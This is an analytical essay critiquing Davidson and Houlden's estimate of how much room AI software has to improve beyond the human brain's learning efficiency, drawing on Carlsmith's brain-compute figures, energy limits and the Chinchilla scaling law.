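Carlsmith's main method counts the signals between nerve cells, or neurons. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, which connect at 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. When a neuron fires, an electrical pulse called a spike travels to its synapses and makes each receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith estimates that an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so between 1e13 and 1e15 spikes cross synapses every second. In the simplest model, each crossing adds a number to a running total in the receiving neuron, which takes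 one FLOP.

The comparison depends heavily on how often neurons fire, which many older estimates put at about 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith prefers a much lower rate, mainly because spikes use so much energy. By one calculation he cites, an average of only 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

He extends the range up to 1e17 FLOP per second because synapses and neurons may do something more complicated than addition. Simple models of when a neuron fires need about 1e13 FLOP per second for the whole brain, and detailed ones need about 1e17. Learning may not add much. If the brain learns roughly as artificial neural networks do, adjusting the connections as it goes takes about twice as much computation as running a network with fixed connections.

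Another approach scales up from a part of the brain whose work computers can already do. An image classifier that handles ten pictures a second, about the pace of human vision, needs roughly 1e10 FLOP per second. Scaling this up to the whole brain requires two estimates: the share of the visual cortex that does comparable work, and the extra computation a classifier would need to match a person in every respect. Depending on these, the result ranges from 1e13 to 3e17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith calls both estimates "very made-up" and treats the result as weak evidence that his main range isn't much too low.

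Carlsmith's remaining methods use the brain's energy supply and its internal communication traffic. The energy supply suggests a maximum of about 1e21 FLOP per second. Comparing the brain's communication traffic with that inside computers gives between 1e16 and 3e17 FLOP per second, but he has not vetted this estimate. Overall, he thinks 1e15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and he puts the chance that a computer would need more than 1e21 at under 10%.

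Much higher figures are possible if the fine chemistry of cells matters. In an informal poll at a workshop on simulating whole brains, participants favoured levels of detail that would take between 1e18 and 1e25 FLOP per second. Carlsmith warns that the experts he interviewed may lean towards low numbers, and that neuroscientists understand very little about how the brain processes information. They have had a wiring diagram of a small worm's 302 neurons since 1986, but when he wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations.

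Research since 2020 has added evidence without replacing Carlsmith's range. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the entire brain of a fruit fly from its wiring diagram, using some of the simplest model neurons available, and correctly predicted which neurons respond to tastes and start feeding. This supports the models of the brain that need less computation, although feeding is much simpler than research. Language models provide another test. One of Carlsmith's example tasks was to read a description of a complex software problem and write code to solve it within an hour, and language models now solve many such problems. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) performs about 200 billion FLOP per token, so it can write 50 tokens a second on 1e13 FLOP per second, the bottom of Carlsmith's range. As with the vision comparison, the weakness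 is that nobody knows what share of a programmer's brain the task uses.

### From a lifetime of learning to a gap of 4 OOMs

Davidson and Houlden multiply 1e15 FLOP per second by 1e9 seconds, or about 30 years, which gives 1e24 FLOP for a lifetime of learning. They assume that a developer will train ASARA with 1e28 FLOP and ASARA will do as much research per FLOP as a human expert's brain. Dividing 1e28 by 1e24 gives a gap of 4 OOMs. They call this "a very toy calculation" and widen the result to between 2 and 6 OOMs.

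Multiplying by a lifetime makes sense only if the figure per second includes the computation used for learning, and Carlsmith does allow for it. But the count starts at birth, so it leaves out everything that evolution built into the brain. AI developers would have to discover an equivalent before their systems could learn with as little computation as people do. The figure for ASARA also covers only one training run, leaving out the failed experiments and earlier models that made the run possible.

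Carlsmith also estimates how much compute would be enough, so the true minimum could be lower. If 1e23 FLOP were enough to learn what a person learns, software would have more room to improve than his estimate implies. But the estimate could be too low for present chips. Carlsmith counts an operation only when a spike reaches a synapse, and he assumes plenty of memory and fast communication. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would need 1e17 to 1e18 updates a second. A chip that couldn't skip the idle synapses would therefore need far more than 1e24 FLOP to learn by the brain's method.

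The table gives the gap, in OOMs, for different values of the two uncertain numbers.

| Brain's computation (FLOP per second) | ASARA trained with 1e27 FLOP | With 1e28 FLOP | With 1e29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 1e15 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1e17 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Davidson and Houlden's range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude matches the middle column, so uncertainty about the brain alone could account for all of it. They mean the range to cover uncertainty about ASARA's training as well, and a tenfold error there would widen it to between 1 and 7. Reaching 1 or 7 would require both numbers to be wrong in directions that compound, so 2 to 6 is a fair summary as long as 1e28 is roughly right and Carlsmith's preferred range contains the true value. If the brain needed 1e19 FLOP per second, the gap would disappear.

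Compressing ten years of progress into one needs at least 10 OOMs of room for improvement, so the chance of it depends heavily on whether the gap is 2 or 6 OOMs. If the gap is 6, the smallest further gain that Davidson and Houlden assume, 4 OOMs, is just enough. Software would have to improve by 8 OOMs beyond the human brain if the gap is 2.

### Whether ASARA would match the brain at work

The assumption that ASARA equals the brain FLOP for FLOP follows from ASARA's definition and a guess about hardware. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the company has enough chips for 1e21 FLOP per second, which would complete a training run of 1e28 FLOP in about four months. The company then uses the same computing power to run ASARA. If it has 1,000 researchers and ASARA multiplies their labour 900-fold, the chips do the work of 900,000 people using just over 1e15 FLOP per second for each, which is about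 the central estimate for the brain.

ASARA needs the same computation to run whatever the estimate for the brain, so the two match only if the brain needs 1e15. If the brain needs 1e17, ASARA does a person's work with a hundredth of the computation, although its training took 100 times as much as a person's learning. Part of that training may have reduced the computation ASARA needs to run, because developers can train a small model for longer to give it the ability of a larger one. In that case, the gap in learning would be less than 2 OOMs if ASARA ran on as much computation as the brain. If the brain needs only 1e13, ASARA is less efficient at both working and learning, and the 6-OOM gap in learning understates how far it is from matching the brain.

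The calculation also compares all the compute used to train ASARA with what one person uses to learn. Each person has to learn separately, but a company can copy a trained model as often as its chips allow. Spread over 900,000 workers, 1e28 FLOP comes to about 1e22 each, a hundredth of what a person uses in a lifetime of learning. But copying doesn't reduce the compute needed for the next training run, so it doesn't add to the room for improvement being estimated.

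### What is known about training computation

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) made the same comparison with a different AI in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, six months before the main model. They assumed that GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2, which implied 1e29 FLOP of training and a gap of 5 OOMs. They presented the work as a rough research note. The gap in the main model is 4 OOMs because Davidson and Houlden used a lower guess for training computation, 1e28 FLOP, and kept the figure for human learning at 1e24. They chose 1e28 as a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest laboratory could manage by the end of the decade.

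OpenAI began releasing a model called GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the技术 name doesn't indicate how much computation was used to train it. Leading developers rarely disclose that figure, so outsiders infer it from the number of chips and the length of the training run. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5e26 FLOP. If physical computation keeps growing a little over threefold a year, the rate implied by Davidson and Houlden's figures, the largest training runs would have reached about 1.6e27 FLOP by the middle of 2026 and would reach 1e28 early in 2028. Based on this extrapolation from a single estimate, 1e28 FLOP is plausible for a system that arrives within a few years.

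Even a reliable figure for a 2026 model couldn't test the assumption, which is about the first AI that can replace a whole research staff (ASARA). The gap would be about 3.3 OOMs if better software produced ASARA early, from a run of 2e27 FLOP, and 5 OOMs if it took until 2030 and 1e29 FLOP. The room left for an explosion therefore depends partly on how ASARA comes about, because reaching it early through better software would already have used up some of the possible gains.

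### Energy and physical limits

The brain runs on about 20 watts, so if it performs 1e15 FLOP per second, it gets 5e13 FLOP from each joule. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips in early 2025 performed about 1e13 FLOP per joule, a fifth as many. The V100, a widely used graphics chip that Carlsmith gave as an example in 2020, performed about 3e11. The brain's lead would therefore have shrunk from about 150-fold to fivefold in five years. Some of the chips' improvement may come from less precise arithmetic, which takes less energy.

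We don't know how much computation the brain performs, so we can't be sure whether AI chips are more or less energy-efficient than it is. If the brain performs 1e13 FLOP per second, 2025 chips were already 20 times as efficient, but if it performs 1e17, they were 500 times less efficient.

Over 30 years a brain uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours, roughly what a household might use in a year or two. Training ASARA with 1e28 FLOP on the same chips would take about 280 million kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling or idle time. That is 50,000 times as much, because the training would use 5 times as much energy per operation and 10,000 times as many operations. Chips that matched the brain's energy use per operation would remove only the factor of 5, although in principle chips could become far more efficient than the brain.

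Physics sets a limit on how far. Landauer's principle states that erasing a bit of information requires a minimum expenditure of energy, as the physicist Jared Kaplan discussed with Carlsmith in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020*. The minimum is

energy per erased bit = k · T · ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3e-21 joules, so 20 watts can pay for at most 7e21 erasures a second. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one loses at least 8 bits, which is how Carlsmith reaches his maximum of about 1e21 FLOP per second. The limit isn't strict, because a computer can in theory avoid erasing information by keeping enough of it to run every step backwards. Engineers call this reversible computing, and nobody has yet built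 a useful machine that does it on a large scale.

Davidson and colleagues assume 10 bit erasures per FLOP, which gives a ceiling of 3e19 FLOP per joule. This is 6.5 OOMs above the chips of 2025 and nearly 6 OOMs above the brain. Ten erasures is a generous assumption. Carlsmith cites a study in which the most efficient existing design for multiplying two 8-bit numbers erased 512 bits. At 512 erasures per FLOP, the ceiling would fall to about 6e17 FLOP per joule, a little under 5 OOMs above 2025 chips. Davidson and colleagues expect only about a 200-fold improvement within the current approach to making chips.

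Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is much closer to its limits than these figures suggest. In *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, he calculates the energy needed to move signals along the brain's wiring. If an average nerve fibre carries 10 bits a second, reliable signalling takes about one watt in total, or a tenth of a watt at lower rates or with less reliability. Estimates of the energy the brain actually uses for signalling are within about one OOM of this. He also argues that a synapse multiplies and adds, which takes far more energy than flipping a switch. The post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* gives his broader conclusion that the brain makes close to the best available trade-off between size, speed and energy for a practical 10-watt computer, and that manufactured computers are approaching the same frontier.

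A reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes the physics, including Cannell's claim that erasing a bit reliably takes about 50 times the minimum energy. Experts whom Carlsmith consulted also think the brain is far from the limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, Wolpert points out that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its fibre. A typical spike in the cortex releases at least ten billion times k · T. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, the physicist Jess Riedel says that the nerves that make a leg kick use far more energy than sending the signal requires, partly because a large system with many moving parts needs redundancy. The machinery that builds proteins is more efficient, coming within about one order of magnitude of Landauer's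 limit, according to research that Carlsmith cites.

Much of this dispute is about which limit to use. Cannell takes the brain's layout as given and asks how little energy its wires could use to carry their signals. Wolpert and Riedel compare the energy the brain uses with the minimum that physics allows for the same information. A spike's energy can be close to the first limit and ten orders of magnitude above the second. Cannell's limit is more practical for designing chips, since engineers also have to move signals along wires.

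Neither answer changes the estimate for software, because the simulation holds hardware fixed. A brain that moves signals almost perfectly could still learn slowly. Chip efficiency matters for a broader explosion in which AI also designs better hardware. Davidson and colleagues think better hardware could add about 6 OOMs to the gains from software.

### How much data a child needs

The gap can also be measured in data instead of computation. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, say that children can learn language from fewer than 100 million words, and that large language models typically need three or four OOMs more. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 27 trillion words, over 5 OOMs more than a child gets.

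The ratio exaggerates how much text a model needs to learn one language, because Qwen3's training text covers more than a hundred languages, along with programming and mathematics, which is more than any child learns. In the first BabyLM contest, in 2023, the winning entries learned from at most 100 million words and still outperformed models trained on trillions, according to the organisers. The tests covered grammar and basic comprehension, which are much less demanding than research. Entrants could also train on the same text many times, which reduces the data needed but not the computation.

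Children also learn from much more than words. About a million nerve cells carry signals from the eye to the brain. If each sent only one number a second, they would deliver 1e15 numbers in 30 years, far more than the 3.6e13 tokens used for Qwen3. So whether people learn from less data than machines depends on what counts as data. But vision can't fully explain how children learn to speak from so few words, because children born blind also learn to speak.

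Board games avoid some of these complications because people and programs both learn by playing. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned Go by playing itself about 4.9 million times. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. The program became stronger than any human player, so it needed fewer than 4.9 million games to reach human level. People also learn from teachers and books, which the program didn't have.

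Davidson and Houlden count one data point for each second of life, or 1e9 in 30 years. A brain that performs 1e15 FLOP per second then spends 1e15 FLOP on each data point. If a developer used 1e28 FLOP to train ASARA on 1e14 tokens, the training would spend 1e14 FLOP on each token. The brain would then use ten times as much compute on each data point but 100,000 times fewer data points, so it would use 10,000 times less compute in total, which is the gap of 4 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden regard the small number of data points as a sign that the brain is "undertrained", meaning that it gets too little data for its size.

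## The undertrained brain: a scaling law used far outside its data

Davidson and Houlden guess that with enough data, human learning could be 10 to 100,000 times as efficient. The upper figure, 5 OOMs, is the largest single gain they assume over the brain. They get it by taking a formula for how a language model's performance depends on its size and training data, and applying it to a network with as many connections as a brain. They acknowledge that the best balance of size and data might be completely different for a brain.

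### The Chinchilla law

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot of it. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) looked for the best balance by training more than 400 language models. The models had 70 million to 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns, and each was trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

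A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss measures how little probability it gave, on average, to the token that actually came, so a lower loss means better prediction. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from having too little data. The published coefficients are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

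Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance in two other ways that do not use this formula. All three methods implied that a developer with more computation should increase size and data in roughly equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took as much computation as an earlier model, Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and was trained on less than a quarter of the data. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task, and its ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule only gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers who want a model that needs little computation to run often train a smaller one on far more data.

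In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to replicate Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. They recovered 245 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each run's loss from the colour of its point. Hoffmann and colleagues had put one exponent, which determines how fast the best model size grows with computation, between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow interval would require about 600,000 training runs, but the original team probably had fewer than 500. A member of that team later explained that the fitting program had stopped too early.

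The replication's refitted formula agrees with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the original coefficients imply about 70. But for training runs of 1e26 FLOP or more, the refitted formula is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, so the rule is much less precise at that scale.

### The calculation for a brain

Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's 1e14 synapses as parameters and its 1e9 seconds of learning as data points. With the published coefficients, the formula then gives

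loss = 1.69 + 0.007 + 1.240 = 2.94

The size term has almost vanished, and nearly all of the avoidable error comes from the shortage of data.

The next step is to find the model that reaches the same loss with the least training compute. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 6ND in total. The two avoidable terms must still add up to 1.247, but the split between them can change. Compute is lowest when α times the size term equals β times the data term, because shifting a little compute between size and data then no longer reduces the loss. This makes the size term 0.563 and the data term 0.684. Solving for N and D gives a model with 255 million parameters trained on 8.4 billion tokens, which would take 1.3e19 FLOP. By the same formula the brain uses 6e23 FLOP, close to the 1e24 estimated earlier for a lifetime of learning. The smaller model therefore needs about 47,000 times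 less compute, a difference of 4.7 OOMs.

Different versions of the coefficients give similar results.

| Coefficients | Loss for the brain | Cheapest equal model | Saving, one data point a second | Saving, ten a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as published | 2.94 | 255 million parameters, 8.4 billion tokens | 4.7 OOMs | 3.9 OOMs |
| Original, before rounding | 2.82 | 348 million parameters, 8.3 billion tokens | 4.5 OOMs | 3.7 OOMs |
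| Besiroglu and colleagues' refit | 2.89 | 291 million parameters, 7.0 billion tokens | 4.7 OOMs | 3.7 OOMs |
| Refit including five extreme runs | 2.97 | 222 million parameters, 6.3 billion tokens | 4.9 OOMs | 3.6 OOMs |

The second row reproduces the 4.5 OOMs in Davidson and Houlden's appendix, which Tamay Besiroglu calculated for them. They had read a gain of more than 5 OOMs off a diagram.

In the calculation, the saving in compute comes from using a smaller model, although the word "undertrained" suggests that it comes from more data. The model has roughly 390,000 times fewer parameters than the brain and gets only about eight times as much data. The formula therefore implies that nearly all of the brain's synapses are wasted.

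### How far the brain is from the fitted range

With 1e14 parameters, the brain would be about 6,000 times as large as the largest model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. Its 1e9 data points are a fifth of the smallest amount of data in their stated range. The ratio of data to parameters is a more serious problem than either gap. The rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, and the brain in this calculation has 0.00001.

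The five training runs closest to the brain's ratio had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some had losses up to 70% higher than other models trained with similar computation. Besiroglu and colleagues couldn't explain why, and they left all five out of their main fit because the formula described them badly. At about 1e19 FLOP each, these runs must have used less than a billion tokens, so they resemble the brain in their small amount of data as well as in their ratio. The formula therefore fails for the runs most like the brain, even though they still had tens of thousands of times more tokens per parameter than the brain does. If the formula erred in the same direction at the brain's ratio, the brain's loss would be higher than predicted and the saving larger. Nobody has tested this by training a network anywhere near that ratio.

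It's also unclear what should count as a data point. A person reads about four words a second, so assuming ten data points a second is no less reasonable than assuming one. Vision delivers far more, about a million numbers a second by the earlier estimate, but most of them add little because successive moments of vision are very similar. The next table uses the published coefficients to show how much the results depend on this choice.

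| Data points per second | Saving if the brain's cost is 6ND | Saving if the brain's cost stays at 1e24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 OOMs | 4.9 OOMs |
| 10 | 3.9 OOMs | 3.1 OOMs |
| 100 | 3.1 OOMs | 1.3 OOMs |
| 1,000 | 2.3 OOMs | None |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4 OOMs | None |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because a brain doesn't do more work when we count its experience in smaller pieces. In that column, the saving falls to about 3 OOMs at ten data points a second and disappears at a thousand.

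Treating each synapse as a parameter has a similar effect. A parameter in a language model takes part in processing every token, whereas most synapses are idle at any given moment. If a brain-like network needed a thousand synapses to do the work of one parameter, the saving would fall to just under 2 OOMs. The estimate could also be too low, because the brain may have as many as 1e15 synapses. With training compute calculated as 6ND, that would raise the saving to 5.7 OOMs.

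### Equal loss and equal ability

Davidson and Houlden describe the lower-compute model as having "the same performance as the brain". Taken literally, the calculation implies that a language model with 255 million parameters could do what a person does. GPT-2 medium, released in 2019, is larger, at 345 million parameters, and can't do a researcher's work.

One reason for this absurd result is that loss on text is a poor measure of human ability. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token in passages from the web. The participants were right 29% of the time and GPT-3 56%, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. In a second experiment, 54 people estimated how likely each of two tokens was to be the real one, and their implied loss was higher than that of the smallest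 GPT-2. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, who are bad at stating precise probabilities and had little practice with text split into tokens. The gap in the first experiment narrowed considerably when only whole words were counted. But people who predict text worse than GPT-2 can still write much better than it does, so a model that matches a brain's loss may not match its ability.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained their own model, Chinchilla, with about 6e23 FLOP, the same amount of compute as the brain uses in the calculation, and with close to the ideal balance of size and data. If the brain's only disadvantage were its poor balance, Chinchilla should have been a far better learner than a person. But it scored 67.6% on exam questions in 57 subjects, while human experts average 89.8%. So the brain must learn in a way the formula doesn't describe, and the coefficients fitted to language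 models can't be right for it.

Davidson and Houlden could accept this. Their estimate of the gap between ASARA and the brain already assumes that human learning is much more efficient than AI training, and the undertraining argument is about improving a learner of the brain's kind. The brain's coefficients therefore need not match a language model's, as long as rebalancing the brain's size and data would help about as much. But rebalancing would help less if the brain learned more from each data point. If children need 3 to 4 OOMs fewer words than language models because they learn by a better method, so that each of the brain's data points is worth 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, then the brain is much less short of data than the formula implies. Rebalancing it would then save 0.9 to 2.3 OOMs, depending on the coefficients used.

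Davidson and Houlden multiply the two gains together, but both depend on how data-efficient the brain is. The more data-efficient it is, the more ASARA's training has to improve to match it, and the less there is to gain from correcting the brain's shortage of data. Their estimate counts the first gain in full but takes the second from a formula for language models, which need much more data, so it overstates the total.

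### What later work finds about extrapolation

Scaling laws can be accurate far beyond the data used to fit them. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to models trained on particle-physics data with up to 3e18 FLOP. It then predicted the losses of five models trained with up to 113 times as much computation, each to within 1%. These five models had the same design and the same kind of training data as the earlier ones.

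Other results are less encouraging. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs in the standard way. They then looked for other coefficients that fitted the same runs at least as well, and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest amount of computation in each set. The predicted computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this spread arises because the standard method doesn't find the best fit, but better fitting would not remove all of it. In an artificial example, two sets of coefficients both within 1% of the best possible fit still disagreed by a factor of 75.

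For the brain, changing the coefficients makes little difference, as the first table shows. The model that takes less compute lies inside the fitted range, and the brain's size term is so small that a large error in it hardly changes the loss. But this agreement is not very reassuring, because every row assumes the Chinchilla formula, in which size and data contribute separate errors that add up. *Skaling* (2026) compares this formula with one in which size and data interact. When both were fitted to a full grid of training runs, their errors on the most distant runs were nearly equal. When both were fitted to an L-shaped selection from the grid, the Chinchilla formula's error on those runs was about six times as large as the other formula's. Whether the two terms are separate matters most when one is enormous and the other tiny, as they are for the brain.

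*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) warns that a different training method or different data can change the curve itself. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which better data lowered the optimal number of tokens per parameter even among language models. A brain differs from a language model in its structure, learning method and data, so there is little reason to expect it to follow the same curve.

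### Lives too short to learn more

The best argument that the brain is undertrained doesn't depend on the formula. Developers can train a model on as much data as exists, but Davidson and Houlden point out that organisms don't live long enough to learn for thousands of years. So it would be surprising if a human lifetime happened to contain the ideal amount of data for a network as large as the brain.

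This is a good reason to expect some gain, and it answers the objection that evolution would already have found a better balance if one existed. But evolution could still change the size of the brain, and the formula implies that the human brain is far too large. With the published coefficients, a brain with a thousandth of the synapses would have a loss of 3.00 instead of 2.94. Growing and running a brain takes energy, so an animal that could lose 99.9% of its synapses with so little effect should have evolved a smaller brain. Large brains make more sense if the extra synapses help an animal learn from limited experience, but then shrinking the network would lose some of that benefit and save less than calculated.

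The formula can also estimate the gain from a longer life alone. By the published coefficients, a model trained with the brain's 6e23 FLOP and the ideal balance of parameters and data would reach a loss of 1.93. To reach the same loss, a network with 1e14 parameters would need about 400 times as much data as a person gets, which would take 12,000 years at one data point a second. With the refitted coefficients, it would need about 210 times as much data, or 6,400 years. A longer life would therefore account for 2.3 to 2.6 of the 4.7 OOMs, and the rest comes from assuming that a far smaller network could do as well.

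Even this lower figure rests on the assumption that the brain learns no more from each data point than a language model does. If each data point were worth 1,000 tokens, a longer life would be worth 1.3 OOMs under the published coefficients. The argument from short lives therefore supports a gain of perhaps 1 to 2.5 OOMs, roughly the lower half of Davidson and Houlden's range of 1 to 5. The upper half depends on a formula fitted to networks very different from the brain.

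## The other assumed gains over the brain, and their total

More training data is one of seven ways Davidson and Houlden think a machine could learn more efficiently than a person. They give a range for each gain and combine the ranges to estimate how far the effective limit lies beyond the brain.

| Assumed gain | Range | In OOMs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 | Calculation from a scaling law |
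| Only relevant data | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 | Calculation from hours of study |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 | Interviews and guesses |
| Freedom from biological constraints | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 | Interviews and guesses |
| The best of human variation | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 | Calculation from IQ scores |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 | Interviews and guesses |
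| Better coordination | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 | Interviews and guesses |

Davidson says he arrived at the guesses by asking various people how learning could become more efficient than it is in the brain and how large they thought each gain might be, then having others review the results. The three calculations contribute about 2 to 7 OOMs to the total and the four guesses another 2 to 7, so guesses make up about half of both the low and high estimates.

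### Where the individual figures come from

The gain from relevant data is the simplest to calculate. Someone training to be a machine-learning expert spends at most eight hours a day learning relevant material. A machine could do so around the clock, a threefold gain. If the person manages only two or three hours a day, the gain is about tenfold. It could be larger still, since 10,000 hours of study is only about 1/28 of the 1e9 seconds estimated for lifetime learning. But this counts all the other hours as wasted, although children spend many of them learning to see, move and speak.

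A reader of the group's earlier estimate objected that much of the most valuable learning happens in the first two years of life, and that evolution has had a long time to optimise it. If nothing could shorten those two years, improving later schooling could cut the computation needed to match a person by at most a factor of 15, because two years is one fifteenth of the 30-year total.

For human variation, Davidson and Houlden imagine combining the most favourable genetic variants in one person. They estimate that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning would add about 30 IQ points, so 100 extra points would be worth a little over three doublings, or a factor of 10 in computation. Both steps go beyond anything observed. If IQ scores followed a normal distribution all the way up, about one person in 80 billion would score 100 points above the average. Nobody knows what such a person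 could do in research, or whether each further doubling of computation would add another 30 points.

Davidson and Houlden base their range for better data on the observation that people learn much faster from an outstanding teacher who has organised the material well. AI could prepare even better material, including demonstrations of superhuman work. They call a 300-fold gain plausible, but cite no measurement of how much either kind of improvement helps.

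Davidson and Houlden list three ways biology constrains the brain. Signals travel slowly between distant parts of the brain, which limits how it can be organised. Synapses can't share a value, whereas an AI program can learn one edge detector and apply it to every part of a picture. Each synapse also adjusts itself using only local information, but standard AI training works out how every parameter in the network contributed to an error. Chips have constraints too, such as the time it takes to fetch data from memory. And evolution could fit the brain's hardware and software to each other, which AI researchers can't do while the hardware is fixed. Davidson and Houlden say the overall gain is hard to estimate and suggest a factor of 3 to 100.

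The case for better learning algorithms is that evolution searches blindly and sometimes gets stuck with a bad design. For example, a giraffe has a nerve that runs down its neck and back up again, ending close to where it started. The brain's learning algorithm also has to fit in the genome, which limits it to about 1e9 bits, while AI could write a far longer one. These are reasons to expect some gain, but a longer algorithm isn't necessarily better, and we can infer almost nothing about the size of the gain from them.

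Coordination is an odd item on a list of learning gains, because it would help a team more than it would help any one system to learn. Copies of an AI could share their internal activations directly, while people have to coordinate through language. But the model already has a parameter, λ, for the effort that researchers waste when many of them work at once, so at least part of any benefit from better coordination belongs there.

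### Adding the ranges

Separate gains multiply, so the low ends of the seven ranges give a combined factor of 7,290, or just under 4 OOMs. The high ends give a factor of 90 trillion, or 14 OOMs.

The paper originally gave the upper sum as 12 orders of magnitude. Soon after its release, Lukas Finnveden added up the high ends (5, 1, 2.5, 2, 1, 1.5 and 1) and got 14, and Davidson corrected the text. The forecast didn't change, because he and Houlden had already capped the range at 10, since the full sum seemed extremely high and they might have counted some gains twice. The correction means the cap lowers the total by a factor of 10,000 instead of 100, but it gave no reason to think the gains overlapped a hundred times more than Davidson and Houlden had thought. The cap is therefore a judgement about what total is believable and isn't derived from the listed gains.

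Some cut is reasonable even without any overlap, because all seven gains are unlikely to be near the top of their ranges at once. If they were independent, the chance that every one fell in the top fifth of its range would be about 1 in 78,000. Suppose that each gain is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, measured in OOMs, and that the size of one says nothing about the size of another. Then

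mean of the total = sum of the midpoints = 8.9 OOMs

variance of the total = sum of (width of each range)² ÷ 12 = 2.0

The totals have a standard deviation of 1.4 OOMs, and 90% of them fall between about 7 and 11. Davidson and Houlden's range of 4 to 10 has a midpoint of 7, almost 2 OOMs below the mean total. About 90% of the totals are above 7, and about a quarter are above the cap. Their range is therefore pessimistic about the room for improvement compared with a straightforward combination of their own figures.

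Two thirds of the variance in the total comes from the first gain, more data, which has by far the widest range. The argument from short lives supports a gain of only about 1 to 2.5 OOMs from more data. With that narrower range, the mean total falls to 7.7 OOMs and the 90% range becomes roughly 6 to 9, so the total is nearly always below the cap of 10. The cap is therefore sensible for anyone who doubts the scaling-law calculation, although this isn't the reason Davidson and Houlden give.

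### Overlap and correlation

Counting one improvement under two headings makes the total too high. Because synapses can't share values, the brain may need many copies of the same detector, and a machine could save computation by storing only one. But the scaling-law calculation already replaces the brain with a far smaller model, too small to hold all those copies, so including the saving under biological constraints counts it twice. Human variation and better learning algorithms may also overlap, since some genetic variants that make people cleverer presumably do so by improving how the brain learns.

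Overlap of this kind should lower both ends of the range, but Davidson and Houlden reduced only the top, from 14 to 10, and left the bottom at 4. Deleting the rows for better data and better learning algorithms would reduce the top by the same amount and also lower the bottom to about 3.

Even gains that don't overlap can be correlated, because they all depend on how close evolution came to the best possible learner. Errors in the guesses can be correlated too, since an interviewee who is optimistic about one gain will probably be optimistic about the others. Correlation leaves the mean total at 8.9 OOMs but widens the range around it. If all seven gains were perfectly correlated, the 90% range would run from 4.4 to 13.4 OOMs. Lowering only the top of the range can't be the right correction for both double counting and correlation, because double counting is a reason to lower the whole range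 and correlation is a reason to keep the extremes.

The list also has to fit with the assumed gap between ASARA and the brain. AI developers already balance model size against data, and their systems already share parameters and learn by non-local rules. ASARA would presumably have these advantages too, yet Davidson and Houlden assume it would need 10,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does. The brain must therefore have other advantages that cancel these and still leave it 4 OOMs ahead. Those other advantages would have to be worth between 5.5 and 11 OOMs, given the paper's ranges for more data and for freedom from biological constraints. Evolution may have built a lot of useful knowledge into the brain, but an advantage of 11 OOMs is hard to believe when the instructions for it have to fit in about 1e9 bits. The two gains therefore probably don't both reach the top of their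 ranges.

The total also assumes that one machine could combine everything the brain does well with everything AI does well, although some of these strengths may be incompatible.

### What rules out larger gains

Adam Scholl, another commenter, asked why the individual ranges stop where they do. Davidson and Houlden admit that the gain from better learning algorithms is hard to know, but put it at 3 to 30. Scholl asked why it couldn't be 300, or 3 million, and raised the same question about the top figure of 300 for better data. As far as he could tell, known physical limits barely constrain either number, and he found no argument in the paper that larger gains were impossible or even less likely. Someone replied that the overall range comes from adding up a long list of arguments, which explains the total but not the individual ranges Scholl had asked about.

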